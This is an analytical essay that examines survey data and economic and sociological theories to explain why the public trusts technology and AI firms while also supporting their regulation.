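# Why people trust technology firms yet want them regulated, and what this means for AI companies

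## What surveys show about trust in technology firms and support for regulation

Many people say they trust technology firms, or at least the firms' products, but many also want governments to regulate those firms more strictly. These answers seem to conflict, since someone who trusts a firm to behave well has little reason to want it inspected. The apparent conflict matters to AI companies, meaning the firms that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. They want the public to accept their products and their growing role in the economy, and how they should seek that acceptance depends on why people answer as they do.

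Trust is a willingness to depend on someone for a particular thing when they could let you down. A person can trust a search engine for train times but not trust its owner with their medical history. Trustworthiness is the competence, goodwill and honesty that make trust well placed. Surveys of the public measure only trust, which people can place in a dishonest firm or withhold from an honest one. Self-regulation means rules that firms write and enforce for themselves, alone or through an industry body. Legitimacy is the general belief that an organisation's conduct and power are proper. A firm can make things that people rely on every day and still lack legitimacy if they think it shouldn't have so much power.

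Whether people's trust in technology firms contradicts their support for regulation depends heavily on what pollsters ask. Some ask about trust in the whole industry. Others measure brand trust by asking whether a named company or product will "do the right thing". Others measure responsible-use trust by asking whether firms will develop or use AI responsibly. In the United States, answers to these questions differ so much that they could support either a positive or a negative account of public trust in the same year.

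### The technology sector

The usual source on trust in the technology sector as a whole is the Trust Barometer, an annual survey by the public relations firm Edelman. For the latest edition, Edelman (2026) surveyed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries and asked a quarter of them how much they trust businesses in each of 17 industries "to do what is right". Technology scored 73%, tied with education for the highest score. It had fallen 3 points in a year, a drop that only hotels and hospitality matched. Trust varies widely between countries. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, put the United States about 30 points below China, and the gap is wider for AI companies.

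Technology's first place on this list means less than it sounds. Sixteen of the 17 industries scored between 63% and 73%, so technology leads banks and insurers by only ten points. Social media came last at 50%, even though social media firms are ordinarily considered technology firms. Respondents decide for themselves what "technology" covers, and many evidently aren't thinking of companies like Facebook.

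Trust was also lower in five particular parts of the technology sector than in the sector as a whole. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) put trust in the sector at 76% a year earlier, and also reported 68% for app developers, 61% for semiconductor firms, 56% for AI companies, 51% for makers of autonomous vehicles and 50% for virtual reality companies. Other parts of the sector may well have scored higher, but the likelier explanation is that people respond more favourably to the word "technology" than to the name of a particular kind of business. For AI companies, the starting figure is therefore 56%, 20 points below that for the whole sector.

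Respondents rate their trust on a scale from one to nine, and Edelman counts anyone who answers six or higher as trusting. Six is one step above the midpoint, so the 73% includes people who trust the industry only mildly and could easily also want someone to oversee it. The question does not cover rules, regulators or what should happen when a firm does wrong.

The international average has two further weaknesses. Each country counts equally regardless of population, and the survey runs online. Only 35% of people in Kenya and 39% in Nigeria use the internet, and Edelman warns that samples in such countries lean towards the young, the urban and the affluent. Younger and richer people also trust AI most, according to Edelman's 2025 figures. Differences in who answered probably explain some of the gap between trusting and sceptical countries, but not all of it, because India and the United States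 differ by far more than a skewed sample could plausibly produce.

### Brands and products

The polling firm Morning Consult asks about thousands of brands every day, in more than 40 countries. Respondents rate their trust that each brand will "do the right thing" on a four-point scale from "a lot" to "not at all", or say they have no opinion. Laughlin published the results for AI in May in *The AI Trust Report* (2026). He reports most of them as net trust, the share who trust minus the share who distrust, in percentage points.

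OpenAI's ChatGPT had net trust of +72.5 in India and +80.4 in Nigeria, and about +55 in Brazil and Indonesia. It had +18 in the United States, and only six of the 28 countries were lower, including Britain (+11.2), Australia (+6.7) and Canada (+3). Sweden and the Netherlands were both at about +10, below Britain, so Laughlin's own table doesn't quite support his description of the distrust as almost entirely limited to rich English-speaking countries. People's views of business in general also don't predict their views of a brand. In Japan, only 47% trust business to do what is right, the lowest share in any of Edelman's 28 countries, yet Google Search is the most trusted brand there, ahead of Toyota and Panasonic.

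Most other AI brands also have positive net trust scores in the United States. In March and April 2026, 38% of adults trusted Google's Gemini and 15% distrusted it, and Microsoft's Copilot scored about the same. For OpenAI the shares were 32% and 23%, and for Anthropic 17% and 9%, with 73% having no opinion. Equal shares trusted and distrusted the Chinese firm DeepSeek, and Elon Musk's xAI had the lowest score. ChatGPT's net score of +18 is about twice OpenAI's, which hints that people rate products more favorably than firms. But 44% had no opinion of OpenAI, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the gap.

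The average score of +8.5 for ten leading AI brands is poor compared with other brands, and it is not evidence of public confidence. Laughlin ranked 198 categories of brand by how many of the people who know a brand distrust it, and AI came tenth from the worst, just behind prescription medicines and hard seltzer. A category can have a positive score and still rank this badly because Americans seldom say that they distrust a brand. xAI was the fifth most distrusted of the 3,198 brands that Morning Consult tracks, though only 37% of the people who had heard of it distrusted it.

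Trust in AI chatbot brands also doesn't always rise with use. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the share of Americans who told Morning Consult that they use AI chatbots rose from 31% to 49%. Average net trust in the brands rose too until October 2025, when it reached about +12, but then fell while use kept rising. People evidently don't need to think better of a company to use its chatbot more, so companies can't treat the popularity of their products as a measure of public trust.

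In Laughlin's report, net trust among Democrats fell from above +12 in October 2025 to +7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans stayed near +18. He reads the gap as a sign that a Democratic Congress would press harder on copyright, content moderation and antitrust. This assumes that people who distrust firms want rules for them. That's a reasonable guess, but brand data alone can't test it, and the report has no question about whether governments should regulate AI companies.

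### Trust to use AI responsibly

Net trust scores turn negative when the question is about conduct. On 6 May 2026 Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults whom they trust to use AI responsibly. Laughlin again reports the answers as net scores. AI companies got −14, large technology companies −18, the federal government −28, banks −7 and hospitals −1. The only positive scores went to the respondents' friends (+5), their families (+7) and themselves (+16), which suggests that people tend to think the risk lies with somebody else.

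The brand scores come from Morning Consult's daily tracking, so ChatGPT's +18 and the companies' −14 come from separate samples. Both samples represent the American public within a few weeks of each other, however, so the gap most likely comes from the questions. People asked whether a chatbot will "do the right thing" probably consider whether it works and doesn't cheat the user, while those asked whether a company will "use AI responsibly" probably also consider others it might harm. Scores for AI companies also differed widely by income, from +11 among adults in households earning $100,000 or more to −22 among those in households earning under $50,000.

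Morning Consult also showed people a list of statements about American AI companies and asked which they agreed with. The most popular favourable statements were about usefulness, with 31% agreeing that the companies make information easier to get and 30% that they advance medical and scientific research. Only 13% thought the companies were upfront about the risks of their products. Just 12% called the leaders generally credible and trustworthy, while 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither statement about the leaders, which suggests that most Americans have not made up their minds about them. The most common complaints were about effects such as misinformation (39%) and threats to jobs (38%).

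Other pollsters also find low trust when they word the question differently. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. Asked how much confidence they have in U.S. companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 59% of respondents said "not too much" or "none", 25% said "some", and 8% said "quite a bit" or "a great deal". In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the U.S. government's ability "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", up from 62% in 2024.

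Pew doesn't publish net scores, but counting "some" confidence as trust gives −26 for companies and −42 for the government. These scores are well below Morning Consult's −14 and −28, as one might expect given the polls' different wordings and answer scales. The gap between companies and government is similar, though, at 16 points in Pew's poll and 14 in Morning Consult's. In both polls, Americans think poorly of the firms and worse of the government.

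The third poll is by Bentley University and Gallup. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of that group with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question covers all businesses, including shops and insurers that buy AI systems, so it doesn't measure trust in AI companies specifically. The results are close to Pew's, which suggests that few respondents distinguish carefully between AI companies and other businesses that use AI.

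### The decline in American confidence

American distrust of technology firms predates chatbots. By Edelman's measure, trust in the sector fell from 73% in 2015 to 63% in 2025, still a clear majority. Pew's 2018 survey used a similarly worded question and found much less trust, with only 28% saying they could trust major technology companies to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". Edelman asks how much people trust the sector and counts any answer above the midpoint, while Pew's figure counts only people who expect companies to do what is right at least most of the time. Many people would count as trusting under Edelman's measure but not under Pew's. In the same Pew survey, 51% wanted the government to regulate these companies more than it did, and 74% said the companies' products and services had done more good than bad in their own lives.

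For the American Institutional Confidence Poll, the polling company YouGov interviewed 5,400 Americans in the summer of 2018 and reached 2,370 of them again between July and October 2021, adding new respondents to replace the rest. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* reports that in 2018 Amazon was the second most trusted institution on a list that included the military, the courts and banks, and Google was the fourth. By 2021 both were in the middle. Facebook went from third-least trusted to least trusted among the institutions included in both years. Confidence in every institution fell over these three years, but the average scores of the three technology firms fell the most, by 13% to 18%.

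By the second round of interviews, held during the pandemic, people depended more on Amazon and Google but trusted them less. The researchers had expected confidence in both firms to rise, because Amazon was delivering people's groceries and Google was answering their questions. Confidence fell in every group by age, race, sex, education and party. Among age groups, it fell most in the youngest fifth of the sample, and the drop among Republicans was more than 1.5 times the drop among Democrats. Chatbot users showed a similar pattern of greater dependence and lower trust in 2026.

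The party pattern has since reversed, at least for AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties did not differ meaningfully. Confidence in the government as a regulator shifted with the change of president. Between 2024 and 2026, the share lacking confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. People's answers about trusting "companies" and "government" depend a good deal on how they feel about who is in office and which side the firms appear to be on. Findings that hold in both parties, such as the majority in each with little confidence in companies, therefore deserve more weight than changes of a few points from one year to the next.

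### Support for regulation beside the trust figures

Support for regulation is harder to measure than trust because the polls with the best trust questions mostly don't cover it. Pew's two 2026 questions measure confidence in regulation rather than support for it. The closest thing to a current measure of support is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In it, 41% of Americans say federal regulation of AI will not go far enough, and 27% say it will go too far. In all 50 states, more people worry about too little regulation than too much.

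The American answers, with what each pollster asked, look like this:

| Subject | What people answered | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Technology sector | Trust it to do what is right (Edelman, 2025) | 63% trust |
| A product, ChatGPT | Trust it to do the right thing (Laughlin, 2026) | +18 net |
| AI companies | Trust them to use AI responsibly (Laughlin, 2026) | −14 net |
| U.S. companies | Confidence that they develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues, 2026) | 33% some or more, 59% little or none |
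| Businesses | Trust them to use AI responsibly (Gallup, 2026) | 27% a lot or some |
| U.S. government | Confidence that it regulates AI effectively (Gottfried and colleagues, 2026) | 25% some or more, 67% little or none |
| Federal AI rules | Will they go too far, or not far enough? (Stanford HAI, 2026) | 41% not far enough, 27% too far |

The supposed contradiction exists only if the same people hold both attitudes, and national percentages are weak evidence of that. If a share T of the public trusts the firms and a share R wants more regulation, the share holding both views is at least T + R − 100% and at most the smaller of the two. Since 63% of Americans trust the technology sector and 41% think AI rules will fall short, between 4% and 41% of the public hold both views. These figures are equally consistent with many people trusting technology and wanting it regulated, and with a public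 split into contented users and worried critics with almost no overlap. The evidence that people hold both attitudes toward the sector is therefore weak, and weaker still because a score of six out of nine counts as trust.

There is better evidence that people like technology firms' products and want the firms regulated than that they trust the firms and want them regulated. In Pew's 2018 survey, 74% of American adults said the products had been good for them and 51% wanted more regulation of the companies. The same sample answered both questions, so at least a quarter must have held both views. But this is less puzzling than trusting the companies while wanting them regulated. People can find a search engine useful and still want rules for its owner, just as they can enjoy a restaurant and want its kitchen inspected. In the same survey, 28% trusted the companies, so it doesn't show widespread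 trust that would conflict with wanting regulation.

In the United States, majorities have little confidence that technology firms will handle AI responsibly, and more people fear too little regulation than too much. The contradiction between trusting firms and wanting them regulated therefore disappears when the question is how firms handle AI, at least in that country. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study bears on whether distrust leads people to want regulation.

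Outside the rich West, high trust in technology firms is well established. ChatGPT's trust scores in India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria are at least three times its score in the United States. People in parts of Southeast Asia also trust their governments with AI. According to Stanford HAI, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% across the countries surveyed. Indonesians may also want strict rules, which would be consistent with their trust in the firms, since they would be asking one institution they trust to supervise another. But these surveys measure only trust, and trusting a regulator doesn't prove that people want more regulation.

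In Stanford HAI's comparison, 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. In both Pew's and Morning Consult's polls, Americans trust the government less than the companies it would regulate. So a good part of the public wants more regulation from an institution it trusts less than the firms. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. A person who says that federal rules "will not go far enough" could be asking for strict rules, predicting that Washington will fail to write them, or both, so even someone with no faith in the government could give that answer.

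## The view that people trust firms because rules stand behind them

People's trust in a firm may depend partly on institutional backstops, which are the regulators, courts, inspectors and insurers that limit the harm if the firm fails. Most diners who trust a restaurant, for example, have never seen its kitchen. They may be relying on the cook, on the health inspector, or on the thought that a restaurant that poisons people won't stay open long, and few could say how much they rely on each. If backstops are part of what makes people willing to depend on strangers, it is consistent to trust technology firms and also want rules for them, because the trust depends partly on the rules. It would be more puzzling if people trusted the firms and wanted the rules removed.

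### Trust between strangers

In a 1986 study, the sociologist Lynne Zucker traced how this kind of trust developed in the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Much of the trust in American business had been what she called process-based, growing out of repeated dealings between people who knew each other's record. Then immigration and internal migration mixed people of different backgrounds, trade spread over longer distances, and firms grew, failed and changed hands so fast that buyers often had no record to judge by. In Zucker's account, institution-based trust filled the gap. It rests on formal arrangements that give people reason to trust a stranger, such as licences, audits and insurance. Firms can buy some of these, so there is a market in producing trust. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) builds on Zucker's account.

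Shapiro explains why personal trust isn't enough for a modern economy. People depend on strangers dozens of times a day, from the plant that purifies the water for their coffee to the company that makes their sleeping pills. They can try to protect themselves, but each method has limits. Avoiding strangers means giving up most of the benefits of specialisation. Spreading the risk over many strangers adds more people to watch. Dealing only with familiar people doesn't work with a large corporation, whose friendly local agent is a "personalized smokescreen" for a collective business. Nobody can negotiate a contract with every firm they use, and people often hire an expert because they don't know enough to write the instructions, as when a driver goes to a mechanic because they can't tell which parts are worn out.

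Shapiro uses "impersonal trust" for the trust people place in firms whose conduct they can't specify, watch, judge or punish. Chatbot users are close to this position. They can't see how a company trained its model or what it does with their conversations, and each is one customer among millions. But they can leave, whereas a surgical patient, one of Shapiro's extreme cases, can't reverse the operation.

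Shapiro argues that many people accept such a position because they rely on specialists, whom she calls the guardians of trust, to do the distrusting for them. These specialists' methods imitate what people would do for themselves if they could. Professional codes and regulations substitute for a contract, licensing boards and inspectors substitute for personal knowledge of someone's record, and deposit insurance substitutes for spreading savings across banks. A saver who walks into an unfamiliar bank branch is therefore relying on regulations, inspectors and deposit insurance as well as the bank.

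Mark Granovetter, the sociologist whom Shapiro was answering, held that such arrangements substitute for trust rather than produce it. If he is right, an insured saver doesn't really trust the bank, and polls about trust in regulated industries partly measure faith in regulators. Shapiro replies that an arrangement would be a substitute only if it removed nearly all the uncertainty. Anything less, including long acquaintance, makes people more willing to take the risk. Her reply is sound, since an inspected firm can still let its customers down. But Granovetter's point matters to companies even if his wording is too strong, because a firm that owes its good name partly to an inspector could lose some of it if the law changed.

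In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, the Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1997) applied the same reasoning to whole political systems, arguing that democracy breeds a culture of trust by institutionalising distrust. Regular elections and independent courts rest on the assumption that powerful people may abuse their position. The accountability and transparency that follow give citizens grounds for trusting one another and their institutions. Braithwaite (1998), an Australian criminologist who studies regulation, likewise argues that a society that builds distrust deeply into its institutions can let trust flourish in daily life. He adds that more trust creates more opportunities to betray it, so a society that succeeds in encouraging trust needs more protection.

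*The Sanction of Authority* (2021) applies the argument to AI and makes it much stronger. It claims that the public will trust AI only if a robust system of regulation gives people some guarantee against harm, and that until then they have good reason to withhold trust. It also claims that distrust won't discipline the companies, because it won't show up in the market. American data fit that last claim fairly well, since chatbot use kept rising after trust in the brands began to fall. The claim that trust arises only with regulation is harder to defend. In the United States a company can release a chatbot without any agency's approval, yet more Americans trust ChatGPT than distrust it. Courts and consumer law do still stand behind the product, but they stand behind nearly every product in nearly every country, so if they count as regulation, the claim is almost impossible to test.

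### Markets in which buyers can't tell good from bad

Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking what happens when sellers know more than buyers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of second-hand cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Owners learn whether their car is good, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the better remaining cars keep theirs too.

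In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality, so every sale could make both sides better off. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, every car is for sale, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so no cars sell at any price. If both sides knew equally much about each car and buyers had enough money, all the cars would sell, with an average gain of 0.5 per car.

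Akerlof argues that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the sales that honest firms lose because buyers can't tell which firms are honest. Honest firms should therefore welcome anything that exposes or excludes dishonest ones, which is one reason to expect some support for regulation from within an industry.

His remedies are mostly private, however. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying. He also lists licensing, and allows that government intervention may sometimes benefit everyone. So his argument supports having some backstop, but not necessarily a regulator. Brands protect buyers well when buyers soon discover that a product was bad and know whom to blame. A search engine that gave wrong train times would lose its users within weeks. Brands give much weaker protection against harm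 that appears years later or falls on people who never bought the product.

### What a test is worth to trusting and distrustful buyers

A small calculation shows how people with quite different levels of trust can want the same rule. Suppose a good product is worth +10 to the buyer and a bad one −50. Before any product goes on sale, a public body tests it, rejecting 90% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. A buyer who believes that a share *p* of products are good expects the following from each product that a firm tries to sell, counting a rejected product as zero:

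- without the test, 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 50
- with the test, 0.95 × 10*p* − 0.10 × 50(1 − *p*) = 14.5*p* − 5

Buyers who expect a loss stay away and get zero.

| Share of products the buyer thinks are good | Expected value without the test | Expected value with the test | Gain from having the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.40 | 9.36 | −0.04 |
| 90% | 4.00 | 8.05 | 4.05 |
| 80% | −2.00 (stays away) | 6.60 | 6.60 |
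| 50% | −20.00 (stays away) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 30% | −32.00 (stays away) | −0.65 (stays away) | 0 |

A buyer who thinks 90% of products are good would buy without the test, but the test doubles the expected value of buying. A buyer who thinks 80% are good will buy only if there is a test. Only buyers who think more than about 98.9% of products are good would prefer no test, because for them the loss of the 5% of good products it wrongly rejects outweighs the benefit of catching the few bad ones. People can therefore trust a firm a great deal and still want it tested, unless their trust is close to complete.

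As customers, people want the rule more as their trust in firms falls, but only until they think about 83% of products are good, the point at which they would stop buying untested ones. Customers near that point want testing most, and below it, demand for the rule falls along with trust. Someone who thinks half the products are bad gains less from the test than someone who thinks a tenth are, and someone who thinks 70% are bad gains nothing, because even tested products look like a poor bet. People with the deepest distrust might prefer a ban, or might want testing for the sake of others, which the calculation leaves out.

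With the test in place, the 90% buyer believes that 98.8% of approved products are good, and the 80% buyer believes that 97.4% are. If a pollster interviewed them, both would say they trust the approved products and both would object to abolishing the test, which is the apparent paradox, though one of them wouldn't buy without the test.

The tester doesn't need to be very good, either. The 80% buyer enters the market once the test catches just over 24% of bad products, and the 90% buyer is better off with any test that catches more than 9%. This may be partly why many Americans want more regulation from a government they trust less than the companies, since people can be better off with a regulator even if they think it's mediocre.

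The calculation leaves out the expense and delay of testing, and the 90% buyer should oppose a test if these come to more than 4.05 per product. It also supports introducing a test much more strongly than tightening one, since raising the share of bad products caught from 90% to 95% is worth only another 0.25 to the same buyer. Pollsters usually ask whether people want more regulation, so the backstop view best explains the answers where people believe there is little regulation now, as many Americans may believe about AI.

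### How approval creates information

The calculation takes the accuracy of the test as given. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, ask where the information comes from. They study approval regulation, which lets a firm sell a product only after a public body has judged tests of it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new medicines. They conclude that such rules can raise consumption even if they do little to make products safer, because the rules force firms to learn and reveal more about their products.

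A working version, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), sets out the steps. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows the product's true quality, *x*, but the firm knows whether its product is of a stronger or a weaker type. The firm can withdraw the product, submit it for approval, or pay for an experiment whose results everyone sees. It can run at most two experiments. The firm earns *x* if the regulator approves the product and nothing otherwise. The regulator's payoff from approval is *x* − *k*, so it wants to approve only products with an expected quality above the threshold *k*. Neither values certainty for its own sake.

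For example, suppose the evidence before any experiment is equivalent to ten trials, with three successes for a strong product and two for a weak one, so that their estimated qualities are 30% and 20%. These numbers satisfy the model's conditions. If the regulator's threshold is 32%, neither product qualifies untested. After one successful experiment, a strong product has 4 successes in 11 trials, or 36%, and qualifies. A weak product has 3 in 11, or 27%, and needs a second success to qualify, with 4 in 12, or 33%.

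The regulator can't see whether a firm's product is strong or weak. Unless strong products are common, it can't approve everything that has passed one experiment, because too many weak products would get through. Instead it may reject some submissions at random, just often enough that a firm with a weak product does no better by submitting than by testing further or giving up. The regulator still approves some weak products and rejects some strong ones. But requiring approval gives firms a reason to pay for experiments that they would otherwise have little reason to run, so the public learns more about the products that reach the market.

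The second half of Carpenter and colleagues' model covers consumers, who use one product at a time and learn about it from experience. After time *t*, a consumer's remaining uncertainty about a product is V(*t*) = 1 / (1/*v* + *t*/*s*²), where *v* is the initial uncertainty and *s*² measures how much luck obscures the product's real quality. Approval regulation lowers *v*. Consumers who are surer of the alternatives abandon a poor product sooner, and will switch to an approved product before an unapproved one that looks slightly better at first. They also respond more to price, since doubts about quality hold them back less.

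This result depends on the assumption that switching products is hard or expensive. If consumers could easily try products and drop them, they would have some reason to prefer the uncertain ones, because they could keep a product that turned out well and lose little on one that didn't. So the model suits medicines and mortgages better than chatbots, which people can try in a minute. It would also suit AI systems that a hospital or bank has built into its work and can't easily replace.

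Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that their model has only one firm, no catastrophic product failures, and consumers who have no biases and learn every test result without effort. They assume that experiments are unbiased and that firms can't anticipate them. An AI company that chose its own tests and published only the flattering results would break those conditions, so the gain in confidence would have no basis.

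In *Approval Regulation*, a set of slides on the theory, Carpenter proposes a test of the model. Consumption should rise after governments introduce approval rules if the rules mainly create confidence, and fall if they mainly keep products out. He cites the economic historian Marc Law, who found that Americans ate more of the regulated foods after their states passed food laws in the early twentieth century. This gives the theory some support, though those laws set quality standards and didn't require approval of each product. Carpenter thought it was too early to draw a conclusion about medicines.

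### Who guards the guardians

Shapiro did more than anyone to develop the backstop argument, but most of her article is about its central weakness. Guardians such as auditors and insurers are also strangers to the people they protect. They know more than those people, work out of their sight and have a great deal of discretion, the same things that made the original firms risky. An accounting firm may get half its revenue or more from a single client, so giving that client an honest bad report can ruin the firm. The companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Swindlers sometimes seek out inspection, hoping for an incompetent or corrupt inspector, because a certificate helps them sell. Others set up a sham insurer to guarantee their own fraud.

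The calculation above shows that a useless tester can leave buyers worse off than no tester at all. Suppose the tester starts approving everything and nobody notices. A buyer who correctly believes that 80% of products are good keeps buying, expecting to gain 6.6 per product, but loses 2 on average. Without a tester, this buyer would have bought nothing and lost nothing. Something like this can happen through regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

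When a guardian fails, people usually ask for another guardian to watch it, and they have to trust that one as well. Shapiro compares this to throwing good money after bad. She adds that every layer makes the service worse, because rules that prevent abuse also take away the discretion people hired an expert for.

Sztompka answers that democracy does most for trust when citizens rarely use the checks on power and keep them for serious breaches. A court that could punish a firm affects how the firm behaves even in years when nobody sues, so each failure needn't lead to a new layer of protection. Braithwaite's regulatory pyramid applies a similar idea to regulators, with an agency starting with persuasion and moving to harsher penalties only if a firm doesn't cooperate. This restraint addresses the cost of oversight better than the honesty of the overseers, because a regulator captured by industry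 also uses its powers sparingly.

Braithwaite's other reply, checks and balances, deals with capture more directly. His later book *Macrocriminology and Freedom* (2022) argues for strengthening the state, the market and civil society together, so that each can restrain the others. Shapiro describes a hierarchy in which every guardian needs another above it, but if guardians watch each other, no guardian is left unwatched at the top.

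Political philosophers debated this question long before anyone applied it to regulators. Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes held that a state must have one supreme power that nobody can check. Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, replies that final authority can belong to the whole system of divided powers, so it is a mistake to look for it in one office. Guimaraes and Sheedy (2017), in *Guarding the guardians*, reach a related result with an economic model. In it, rulers with nobody above them can bind themselves to rules by sharing power, because more people then benefit from the existing order and want to defend it.

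Mutual checking works only if the guardians don't all fail for the same reason. Shapiro writes that overlapping guardians sometimes form a safety net, but that sometimes one failure sets off others among institutions that rely on each other. For AI, it therefore matters who pays and appoints the guardians. An auditor hired by an AI company and an industry body funded by the same company both depend on its money, while a court that can award damages to injured users does not. Khaitan (2023), in *A Fourth Branch of the State?*, asks that constitutional watchdogs have expertise, independence from those with an interest in breaking the rule, and accountability to those with an interest in upholding it. Expertise and independence will be hard to combine in AI, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them.

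Shapiro also does not explain why so few people abuse trust when they have so many opportunities. This counts against her pessimism, because the spiral she describes should have done more damage by now.

### What should happen when a backstop weakens

If people trust firms because rules stand behind them, trust should fall when the rules weaken. But trust depends on what people believe about the rules and the regulator. Carpenter and colleagues note that the gain in confidence disappears if people think the regulator is negligent, or that firms are duping it or colluding with it, even though such a regulator may still keep some bad products off the market. A government could also cut an inspectorate's budget without people noticing, and trust might not change until a scandal years later. A poll taken just after a change in the law may therefore miss the effect. The effect should also differ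 between people. In the calculation, abolishing the test makes the 80% buyer leave the market, while the 90% buyer keeps buying with lower expectations, so sales can hold up among the most trusting customers while confidence drops.

Comparisons between countries loosely fit the prediction, since Indonesians trust both ChatGPT and their government's regulation of AI much more than Americans do. But *Conditional Values* (2026) points out that both trust and distrust in institutions can lead people to welcome AI. Some welcome it because they expect legitimate institutions to steer it responsibly, while others think their institutions are corrupt or biased and imagine that a machine would be less so. People in the second group might not mind a weaker regulator, and a national average mixes them with people who would.

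The American parties offer a closer test. Democrats lost confidence in the government as a regulator of AI after the change of president, and their trust in AI brands later fell too. Republicans gained confidence in the government, and their trust in the brands held steady. The backstop view predicts this pattern, but it could also arise if Democrats came to dislike the administration and the companies they associate with it. These polls can't separate the two explanations. A change in a backstop that neither party identified with would be better evidence, as would experiments that vary the rules and measure trust.

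A longer trend is more awkward for Sztompka's argument. His later article, *Worrying about trust*, reports that trust in rulers and governing institutions declined steadily while democracy spread around the world. If institutionalised distrust breeds trust, trust should have risen. A distinction in Bertsou's *Rethinking political distrust* may resolve this. She separates the vigilance that liberal thinkers built into constitutions, which is usually considered good for democracy, from citizens' actual distrust of their governments, which she considers a threat to it. Constitutional checks may still help people to trust each other and the firms they deal with, even while people lose faith in those who run the checks.

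If that defense of the view is right, regulation can increase public trust in AI companies only as far as people trust the regulator. If the 80% buyer believes that the test catches half of all bad products instead of 90%, the test's value to that buyer drops from 6.6 to 2.6. The buyer would still want the test, but would trust the approved products much less. Federal approval of AI models would therefore probably increase trust in the companies less in the United States than similar approval would in Indonesia or Singapore.

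## The view that people trust the products but not the firms' power

Someone who trusts a surgeon to replace a knee may still not want the surgeon to decide which patients the hospital treats. People may likewise trust a chatbot to explain a tax form but not trust its maker to decide what happens to their data or to other people's jobs. If so, they can consistently trust technology products and want rules for the firms that make them. Unlike in the backstop view, their trust in the products needn't depend on regulators.

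### Trusting someone to do something

Russell Hardin, an American political theorist, described trust in the form "A trusts B to do X". A person might trust a neighbour to water the plants, for example, but not to look after a child. Most philosophers who write on trust think this form is more basic than trusting someone in general, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

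Poll questions often leave out what people are trusting a firm to do. The brand question that Laughlin reports names no task, so respondents have to supply their own, whereas a question about who should decide how AI is used does name one.

Hardin's account of trust between people also predicts limits to trust in technology firms. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the central passage of his book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which argues that we trust someone when we think they value their relationship with us, and so have their own reasons to consider our interests. A chatbot company has such a reason to give its subscribers good answers, since they can cancel. It has much less reason to consider an illustrator whose pictures it trained on, or a worker who loses a job to the chatbot, because neither has a subscription to cancel. Even subscribers have little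 influence over what the company does with their data if they can't find out about it.

Hardin doubted that people could trust large institutions. *Finding Trust in Government* quotes his view that trust in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies. A company with hundreds of millions of users is about as remote as a government, so by his standard few users could trust it either. If so, what they tell pollsters about trusting the company would mostly reflect their experience of its products.

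Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, which roughly match competence, goodwill and honesty. Ability is specific to a field, so a good analyst may be bad at dealing with customers. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person accepts, so a firm committed to profit at all costs will seem to lack integrity to anyone who rejects that principle. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. People can therefore think a company is very good at building chatbots and still doubt its goodwill and honesty.

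Mayer and colleagues modelled trust between two people in an organisation, and their model doesn't fit companies perfectly because a company can hardly feel attached to customers it will never know. When people judge a firm's wider conduct, their trust probably has to rest mainly on its integrity.

### What users can find out

People see evidence of a company's ability whenever they use its product. A programmer who asks a chatbot for code soon finds out whether the code runs. But using the chatbot doesn't show the programmer how long the company keeps the conversation, or whether someone else is using the same model to write election propaganda.

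Most companies' disclosures leave out AI issues that the public ranks among the most important. In March 2026 Just Capital, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their conduct, asked 2,012 American adults to rank issues raised by AI. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports that they ranked preventing harm, deception and manipulation highest, along with keeping humans in charge and protecting personal data. Just Capital then looked at what 110 companies, including six of the largest cloud companies, disclose about AI. Only 16 mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation, and 37 mentioned customers' privacy.

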